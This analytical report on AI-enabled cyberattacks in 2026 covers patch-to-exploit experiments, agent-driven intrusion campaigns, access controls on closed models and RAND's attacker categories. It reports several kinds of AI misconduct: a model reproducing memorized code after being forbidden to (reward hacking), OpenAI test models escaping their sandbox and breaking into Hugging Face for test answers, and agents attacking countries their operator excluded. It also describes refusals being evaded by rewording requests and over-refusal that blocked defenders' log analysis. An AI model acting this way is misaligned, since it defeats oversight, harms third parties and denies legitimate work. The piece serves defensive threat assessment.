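The most realistic test so far concerns the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and users receiving it. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, so a fix appears there before the next version reaches users. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements and doesn't explain the flaws, but someone who studies a change may be able to work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

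Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes into working exploits by itself. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a setup that imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model received the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all information public on that version's release date. The researchers told it to look for fixes that were not yet in the stable release and gave it no further help. The model identified the security-related changes, chose which flaws to attack and worked out how to combine them.

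GLM-5.3 produced working attacks against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In each attack, a web page reads a file on a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

An attacker with such a page could steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The attacker may then be able to log in to some services as the victim, though they would not have full control of the computer. The obvious target at an AI developer would be an employee whose browser is logged in to internal systems.

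The $1,000 doesn't include the cost of making the experiment work. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox tests, including preliminary runs and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could work on the live internet instead, but would still have to pay for some trial and error. The hypothetical gang with $50,000 could not have afforded Epoch's whole project, but if someone published a working setup, the same money would pay for about 50 attacks.

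The six successes were not independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions used the same unpublished flaw, a zero-day. The model combined it with a flaw from a published fix, because Firefox's other protections would otherwise have stopped the attack. The model had only public information, so it apparently found the zero-day by itself. Epoch reported the zero-day to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder until someone finds another flaw to replace it.

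Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because they think attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model, possibly Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about to be released.

Mythos Preview had already done comparable work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (N-days are flaws that are already public) reports that the model built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. GLM-5.3's six successes out of six don't show that it is the better model, because it could choose the most promising fix for each version and only had to steal a file, while Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits could run any code the attacker chose.

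Building an exploit is also only part of an attack. Attackers must find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, as Anthropic points out. With the Firefox exploit, they would need to get the right people to visit the page before their browsers updated. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have a few days to use it. But Anthropic also says that building the exploit has historically been the step most limited by a shortage of experts. GLM-5.3 did that step without an expert's guidance, and it did not refuse, because Epoch had described the task as a security exercise.

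### From one machine to a whole network

Irregular's 13 scenarios are based on real incidents and begin after an attacker has got in. The model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails. According to Pogorelec, GLM-5.3 completed three of them. It used one compromised application to reach internal services, coordinated work on several machines and extracted the target data. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts, and it refused none of the tasks.

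Irregular first saw closed models progress in this way with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 followed about eight months later, which fits AISI's finding that open models are further behind closed ones on network attacks than on short tasks.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review found that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. A model that has memorized the original program can spot a planted flaw because the code has changed, but it can't find a genuine flaw this way, because the original code contains it too. Tests with planted flaws may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds unknown ones. Epoch's Firefox experiment avoids this problem because Mozilla published the fixes after the model's release.

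Irregular then forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. The company calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model gets the expected answer by breaking a rule the test depends on. An attacker whose agent ignores instructions risks hitting the wrong target or being exposed.

By Sanabria's reading of the charts in the Cyber Weapon Index, GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model, has occasionally taken over a whole simulated network. The index is a benchmark from the consulting company Booz Allen, and one of its tests requires a model to gain administrator rights over an entire Windows network. Sanabria also reads the charts as showing that two other models succeeded occasionally, while Mythos and GPT-6 Astra succeeded reliably. Sanabria assumes that nobody defended the network during the test. The review also notes that Booz Allen doesn't give the cost, which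 matters because even a five-figure sum might deter attackers.

### Better harnesses and unpublished flaws

Vincenzo Iozzo found in tests that a good harness, the software around a model, closes most of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus. This suggests that part of the gap between open and closed models comes from that software. An attacker can therefore gain ability by improving the harness, without waiting for a new model.

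Noah Lebovic tested models on real flaws that his team had found but not made public. In *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, he reports that GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, did better than Claude Opus 4.6. The test has ten scenarios, one of which involves taking over customers' accounts at a large American bank. A model can get a perfect score only if it finds and exploits the flaw without help. Lebovic ran each model with two token limits, 5 million and 25 million.

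Lebovic considers the test nearly impossible to game, since the answers are not public and an exploit either works or doesn't. The result is therefore a useful check on the suspicion that open models do well only on public benchmarks. AISI and CAISI had found GLM-5.2 only about equal to Opus 4.6, so it is surprising that the older GLM 5.1 did even better here. With ten scenarios, one or two lucky successes could change the order of the models, and the flaws that one team happened to find may not be typical. It is safer to conclude only that open models' performance does not drop sharply on unfamiliar targets.

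### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker disclosed two vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting, and released emergency patches. Another wave of attacks began four days later. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers by luring them to decoy systems, attributes this wave in *Agents Gone Wild* to a probably Russian-speaking attacker with hundreds of AI agents. The agents used a DeepSeek model in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, so the safeguards on OpenAI's own models did not apply.

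The attacker practised on a private network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut. They went from an empty workspace to control of the first real victim's server in just under four hours, and first took over a whole network two hours later. When the full campaign started, the agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted at least 440 compromised servers and identified 395 of the organisations they belonged to, in 48 countries.

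Most of the break-ins did not go much further. GreyNoise's figures show how far the agents got:

| Result | Victims | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Theft of login details | 280 | 64% |
| Theft of secrets from the operating system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Administrator rights over the whole network | 12 | 3% |

The last figure is low partly because the attacker left many victims alone after the first break-in. Ordinary defences also kept it down. GreyNoise describes an attack that a web firewall stopped, and in some of the takeovers the agents relied on further flaws that had been known since 2021. A frontier developer should have closed such flaws long ago, so its network would probably have been among the harder ones to take over. But the 12 successful takeovers took between five and 144 minutes, so its monitoring team would still have had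 very little time to react.

It is unclear how much skill the attacker contributed. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) says the attacker built the exploit and the agents did most of the work after that. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) says the agents wrote the exploits as well. GreyNoise says the attacker used AI to develop, test and use the exploits, which is compatible with either account.

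The agents were also hard to control. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but the agents attacked organisations in several of them, including Russia and China. A Russian-speaking criminal usually has good reason to leave Russian organisations alone. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to use the stolen access or pass it on to others.

### Other recorded attacks

An earlier campaign with a DeepSeek model was much less successful. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who went after more than 460 targets, partly with an AI agent and partly by hand. Its report came out on 30 July, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

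In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for vulnerable systems, downloaded exploits that other people had published and tried them. When the first product proved a poor target, it chose a more popular one. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 systems it had found in China, examined about 40 and identified three with a vulnerable version. The exploit worked only on systems with a web form that people could use without logging in. The agent found no such form and did not break into any system. Working manually, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

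Unit 42 says the agent failed narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to it. This is plausible, and the PaperCut attacker found hundreds of vulnerable targets less than four months later. But the two campaigns used different flaws and harnesses, so comparing them doesn't show how much the models had improved.

The attacker in Unit 42's case used the model through DeepSeek's online service, giving up the privacy of running a copy. The case shows that a model with few safeguards attracts attackers, but not that they need the weights. The PaperCut reports also identify a DeepSeek model, but they don't establish that the attacker ran a private copy.

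In August 2026, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Open-source agents can run on closed models as well as open-weight ones, so this doesn't show which kind of model the attackers used. Reports of several other campaigns leave the same uncertainty. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a system of many agents, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three further campaigns analysed by the security company TrendAI. These cases are good evidence that AI agents now take part in real attacks, but weak evidence about open-weight models.

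Attackers also use closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a China-based group had used Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. Some security experts were sceptical. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes one who wanted to see logs and doubted that the model would be so cooperative. Another, GreyNoise's Bob Rudis, thought the case mostly illustrated familiar trends. Anthropic's later study of 832 banned accounts covers such misuse more broadly. In another case, VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that investigators recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which an attacker had used Claude and Codex agents for real break-ins while presenting the work as authorised testing.

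These cases show that some attackers accept the risk of a provider watching them, but not what share of attackers prefer closed models, because Anthropic can ban only its own users.

### Why is it so hard to tell which model an attacker used?

A victim sees the effects of an attack, such as unusual logins, commands and network traffic. The commands look much the same whether they come from Claude, GLM-5.3 or a human with a good script. Even if an attack is fast enough to suggest AI help, its speed doesn't show which model the attacker used.

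The model's own records are better evidence. But if the attacker runs a private copy, investigators can get those records only by seizing the attacker's machines or when the attacker carelessly leaves them exposed.

Investigators learned much of what they know about both DeepSeek campaigns through careless mistakes. The PaperCut attacker left three folders on a server open to the internet. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, from the security company Hunt.io, describes their contents, which included the agents' instructions and data from victims. In Unit 42's case, the agent accidentally exposed its owner's files. Intelligence services are less likely to make such mistakes, so the known cases probably underrepresent the attackers that most worry frontier developers.

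A simple calculation shows how little an absence of known cases proves. Suppose investigators identify the model in a share *d* of the attacks that use a private copy of GLM-5.3, and that each identification is independent of the others. The chance that they identify none of *N* attacks is

(1 − *d*)^*N*

This chance stays above 5% for almost 150 attacks if *d* is 2%, and for 13 even if *d* is 20%. Nobody knows *d*, so the lack of confirmed GLM-5.3 attacks is compatible with anything from no attacks to well over a hundred.

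If attackers had used open-weight models to shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, people would have noticed the damage, even without knowing which model the attackers used. The public record is therefore much better evidence about the total harm from AI-assisted attacks than about how many attackers use open-weight models.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert argued in early October that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos, the world would have been "more or less fine". He considered GLM-5.3 as capable as the model that had caused such alarm in April, and more than a month after its release he saw little sign that much had changed. He thought a Mythos release would have accelerated the existing rise in attacks but not caused a sudden jump. He added that events could now test the warnings of unprecedented harm from current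 open models.

Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a run of serious disclosures that some people called "Black October". The disclosures included flaws in the programming language PHP and in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Lambert largely stood by his argument but said that he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability.

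Some of Lambert's critics replied that people at the frontier of AI never predicted a true disaster. In response, Lambert quoted warnings from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had warned that the fallout from such capabilities spreading could be severe. Lambert thought the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" was more reasonable, but that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products.

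Lambert's October evidence doesn't settle what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start, which defenders would not have had after an April leak. A month is also a short time for attackers to adopt a new model and for investigators to report how attackers used it. GLM-5.3 is still some way below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index.

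Much of the disagreement is about what "fine" means. The evidence so far favours Lambert if it means that society would have kept working, but the evidence for his view is much weaker if it means that few people would have suffered serious losses. A frontier developer can remain neutral in this dispute, because it needs to know whether one capable group could use such a model against it, which could happen even in a year when the internet as a whole was fine.

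### More flaws or more harm?

When defenders search with better models, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rises even if attackers change nothing, so a rise in disclosures doesn't by itself mean more attacks. People usually disclose a vulnerability when a fix exists or is on its way, but each fix gives attackers something to study, as the Firefox experiment shows.

According to Ezra and Zhang, who write for the venture capital firm a16z, attackers had historically used only about 6% of published vulnerabilities. At that rate, 1,000 disclosures lead to about 60 exploited flaws. Twice as many disclosures would lead to about 120, or 240 if the share also doubled. They think the share was low partly because exploits took so much time and expertise to build. If they are right, it should rise now that exploits are easier to build.

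Attackers had become faster well before they had AI agents. Ezra and Zhang cite data from the security company Mandiant, which put the average time from disclosure to attack at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. By 2025 the average attack came seven days before disclosure. Professional groups were responsible for much of this, so AI can't be the only cause of fast attacks in autumn 2026. Ezra and Zhang expect AI mainly to let more people attack that quickly and to speed up the use of known flaws.

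The PHP case from October did involve real attacks. Details of two critical flaws leaked early, and attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers four days before the official disclosure and 12 hours before the fix. Such speed is consistent with AI help, but the leak alone may explain it.

Attackers needed no new flaw for two of the autumn's largest incidents. In one, they hit supermarket refrigeration controllers whose weaknesses had been public for months. In the other, thieves got into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance through one engineer's laptop. This fits Sanabria's view that opportunistic attackers rarely need zero-days, because they do no more work than they have to. The number of zero-day attacks is therefore a poor measure of how many criminals use AI. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack for them.

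This reasoning is less reassuring for a frontier developer. If the developer fixes known flaws promptly, a determined attacker can't rely on them and has more reason to use a model to find new ones or to target an employee's laptop.

In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on how to recover from intrusions by attackers using agent frameworks. In November, Google reported more attacks by autonomous agents. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both criminals and sophisticated hacking groups of the kind that often work for states were increasingly using generative AI, including multi-agent systems. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one framework, with no human involved, wrote and launched exploits for flaws that already had patches.

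The NCSC's warning that month connects the rise in AI-assisted attacks more directly to open models, but only as an overall trend.

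## Does restricting closed models still protect anyone?

Restricting closed models still protects defenders, but only against abilities that open-weight models lack. Access controls keep most attackers from using those abilities until an open model catches up. A frontier developer can therefore assume that attackers have at least the cyber capability of open-weight models and still have good reason to restrict its own models.

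### Are the restrictions already moot?

Uren called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to focus less on strong guardrails and export bans, and more on securing their own and companies' systems.

Uren's main example is the careless hacker who relied on two closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past every flag by claiming to be doing authorised security testing and rewording the request. Uren concluded that nobody can tell legitimate security work from criminal hacking without knowing what the user intends.

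However, this was ordinary hacking, for which Uren says attackers no longer need a frontier model, so it is weaker evidence about Mythos. When Uren wrote in June, the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on building exploits, so restricting Mythos Preview still denied attackers considerable capability. GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap at the end of August. Uren was right about the trend but called the debate moot a few months early.

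Saxe complains that the restrictions keep Mythos from many defenders while attackers can run GLM-5.2 in private. Saxe would give more defenders access to closed models even if some attackers got access too. Many defenders who do have access to closed models were running into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

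### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known example of this problem came in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

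The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the security team wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the exposed credentials inside the company.

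Five days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced and without the classifiers that protect its public service. The models used a zero-day to escape their isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

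Hugging Face concluded from this that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an emergency. It added that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The break-in is some evidence in favour of them, because OpenAI later concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. But access controls for customers don't cover a developer's own experiments, so they could not have prevented this intrusion.

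Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected easily jailbroken open models to be capable of similar attacks within months. If they are right, safeguards on closed models will prevent such attacks only until then.

### Who gets which abilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI now give different users access to different levels of hacking ability. Anthropic's general-use model, Fable, is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a flaw into an exploit, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

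| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
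| Benign | secure coding, installing fixes, analysing logs, responding to incidents | allow |

Hugging Face's log analysis seems to belong in the benign category, so any block by Fable was probably a false alarm. Anthropic accepts more false alarms with Fable 5 than with earlier models in order to miss fewer dangerous requests. A capable attacker can avoid these blocks by using an open model, but a defender who hasn't prepared one loses time during an incident.

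Anthropic's rule for which flaws Fable may find depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic illustrates the reasoning with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but today it wouldn't help attackers, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rule should therefore let Fable find more kinds of flaws as open models improve. The block on building exploits doesn't loosen as other models improve, even though GLM-5.3 can already build some. For those exploits, the block mainly stops people who can't run GLM-5.3.

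Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for an exemption from some safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar programme, which began in February. In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two tiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, members of Daybreak Blue can use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol to find flaws, analyse malware and respond to incidents. Daybreak Red covers more advanced defence and offensive work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI released the Red tier's model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, only to a group of trusted customers.

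OpenAI then announced a tighter limit for its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but offer its most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers.

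Vetting users partly answers Uren's objection, because it gives the developer some of the context that a request lacks, but it works poorly for a defender who applies only after a break-in. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted programme after the intrusion, when Hugging Face had already turned to GLM-5.2.

### What is a delay worth?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. If the developer released the closed model to everyone without restrictions, attackers would get it on the same day as defenders.

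Suppose an equally capable open model arrives 120 days after defenders get a closed one. A defender finds a serious flaw on day 30 and takes another 30 days to check it, so the software's maintainers hear about it on day 60. They need two weeks to write a fix, the average that Anthropic reports for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. The fix comes out on day 74, and users have 46 days to install it before the open model arrives.

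If checking takes 90 days instead of 30, the maintainers hear about the flaw on day 120 and defenders have lost their head start. With a lag of 240 days, the same 90-day check would still leave users 106 days to install the fix. Access controls therefore protect users better when the lag is long and defenders work quickly, and they achieve little for a flaw that nobody fixes. A published fix that users don't install can even help attackers, because GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into exploits.

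On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for urgency in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that earlier in the year OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since released open-weight models "only a few months behind the frontier". He said the latest, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his post linked to GLM-5.3's launch page, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

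OpenAI competes with Z.ai and sells some of the tools that Brockman recommends, so the warning also suits its business. But AISI, which has nothing to sell, too tells defenders that they have little time to prepare.

Brockman also described a test on his personal website. GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then spent an hour fixing them. This was easy because one person could approve every change. Software that volunteers maintain and millions of people install takes much longer to repair.

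### Did Project Glasswing use its head start?

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders a head start. The first partners were organisations that build or maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports about 50 partners by 22 May, and the Cloud Security Alliance says the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Partners use Mythos Preview to search their own code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic searches open-source software. Outside security companies check most of the serious findings in open-source software, and Anthropic reports them to the maintainers.

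In the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Progress was slower in open-source software. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings there as serious. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 of those were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Most of the reports were recent, but some overloaded maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

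In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after Glasswing launched. Fewer than a tenth of the 26,153 findings, which covered all severities, had reached maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, could not reconcile the two numbers. Even 421 is under 2% of the findings, and Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights at about the time of these counts.

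The unfixed findings are probably less dangerous than you would expect from their number. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The ledger also tracks Anthropic's own reports, so it is a poor measure of what partners fixed in their products, and outsiders can't easily count those fixes. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and criticised Anthropic for withholding details, which Anthropic says would help attackers before users have updated.

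Epoch AI counted about 2,500 publicly disclosed serious vulnerabilities from 21 major organisations in July, about five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Epoch is almost certain that AI has made flaws easier to find, but says part of the rise may come from more people looking for them.

Epoch AI suggested in June that older models could have found many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. If so, defenders did not need exclusive access to Mythos Preview to find them. The restriction would still have helped by keeping the model's stronger ability to build exploits from attackers while defenders fixed the flaws. This is consistent with the judgement in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the most capable models had so far mainly helped defence, probably because access to them was restricted.

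### What if a rival releases a less protected model?

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, account for competitors that take fewer precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

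Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a different approach, separating what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, and to delay until it does. Otherwise, it would consider a pause but doesn't promise one. "Highly capable" means able to automate or greatly speed up AI research, so these promises don't directly govern access to hacking tools.

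Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics can make a similar argument against clauses that let a company relax its rules because a competitor has weaker ones, since the least careful company then lowers the standard for everyone. The company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether the conditions are met. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still favours honesty about these constraints over promises that a company won't keep.

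OpenAI's conditions prevent the simplest kind of race, because two companies can't keep undercutting each other's safeguards if each must stay more protective than the other. But the conditions offer little protection when the rival's model is open-weight. Anyone can remove that model's safeguards, so almost any restriction on a closed model is enough to make it more protective than the rival's.

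Most of the protection then has to come from the check on overall risk, which has its own weakness. Once GLM-5.3 is public, another model of similar ability adds little risk, and every developer can truthfully say so about its own model even if the total risk is high. Anthropic's policy requires regular risk reports, which should help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports should include a candid account of any model that is dangerous in itself, even if it adds little to the danger from other models.

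The floor assumption suggests that a developer should relax its restrictions only on abilities that an open-weight release has already given to attackers. GLM-5.3 may justify letting more defenders use closed models for tasks that GLM-5.3 does well, but it doesn't justify opening Astra's most advanced cyber features to everyone. A closed competitor's release is a weaker reason to relax restrictions, because the competitor can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model.

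## What should a frontier developer assume about each kind of attacker?

A frontier developer should assume that every capable attacker has the best open-weight model, and that some attackers gain much more from it than others. Lone hackers, small gangs and dishonest employees gain skills they lacked. Leading intelligence services already have those skills, so the model mainly lets them run more operations.

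### RAND's five categories

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) sorted operations against AI developers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a developer can probably defeat operations of that kind.

| Category | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
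| OC1 | hobbyists | one, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | individual professional hackers | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | major criminal groups, insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists | a year | up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | the most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 specialists | years | up to $1 billion | SL5 |

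The figures for OC3 describe a criminal group. An insider has far less money and expertise but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. Attackers in OC4 and OC5 also have the resources of a state, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach from securing weights to securing training methods and kept these definitions.

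RAND based the security levels on a list of 38 ways to steal weights. Experts scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it prevents. If an attack scores 1 for a lone professional and 3 for a criminal group, the defence against it first appears in SL3. If an open-weight model raises the lone professional's score to 2, the defence belongs in SL2.

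RAND warned in 2024 that some scores might change substantially. The 2026 follow-up has its own scores, but its expert workshop took place in May 2025, more than a year before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Until someone repeats the scoring, a developer can allow for AI help by placing attackers in higher categories. RAND defines the categories by how capable an operation is, so a lone hacker whose agents do the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3.

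### What does an open-weight model add?

With $1,000, an amateur could rent the $24-an-hour server described earlier for about 42 hours, or pay for about 21 range runs with GLM-5.2 at AISI's prices. Epoch spent roughly the same amount on computing for each Firefox exploit. An amateur with someone else's harness could therefore make one serious attempt at an exploit that was previously out of reach. Most amateurs still don't count as capable attackers, but a developer should expect more of them to have working exploits.

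Lone professionals gain the most skill. Someone who is good at moving through networks but can't write exploits can have the model write them. A budget of $10,000 pays for 17 days on the server. The PaperCut attacker's agents broke into hundreds of organisations, far more than one person could have managed by hand. A developer should assume that a lone professional can now carry out the hacking part of an OC3 operation.

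Data from closed models also suggest that skill matters less than it did. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave each of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study a risk score from 0 to 100. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in that remainder. The most dangerous attacker stood out for connecting the model to tools that let the model carry an attack from one stage to the next.

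The risk score measures how worrying the misuse was, not whether the attack succeeded. Better detection may explain part of the rise. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the most sophisticated attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic can watch them. If so, the sample covers a narrower range of skill than attackers as a whole, which would make skill look less important than it is.

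Established criminal groups already have exploit writers or can hire them, so an open-weight model mostly helps them work faster and attack more targets. With $1 million, a group could rent ten servers for more than five months. The hypothetical gang of fifteen starts between OC2 and OC3, and the model brings its hacking close to OC3.

Insiders may gain more from open-weight models than any other attacker in OC3. A disgruntled researcher may know where the weights are and have permission to use them, but not know how to gain further permissions or copy files unnoticed. An open-weight model on a home computer can help with both, and the employer can't see what the researcher asks it.

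Intelligence services gain the least skill from open-weight models. In OC5, RAND's highest category of attacker, their specialists are years ahead of anything public, so they can learn little from a downloaded model. RAND gives the example of a Chrome exploit that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the people and tools pays much less for each additional attack, and can use the same exploit several times.

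RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and agents that take over routine work would let the same staff carry out more. RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, so they don't show the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after two attempts and about 40% after ten.

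The table shows how the assumptions change for each attacker.

| Attacker | Old assumption | With the best open-weight model | What may lie above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | simple, mostly untargeted attempts | some working exploits, but poor judgement | a jailbroken closed model |
| Lone professional (OC2) | a few weeks of one person's work | the hacking part of an OC3 operation | stolen accounts for closed models |
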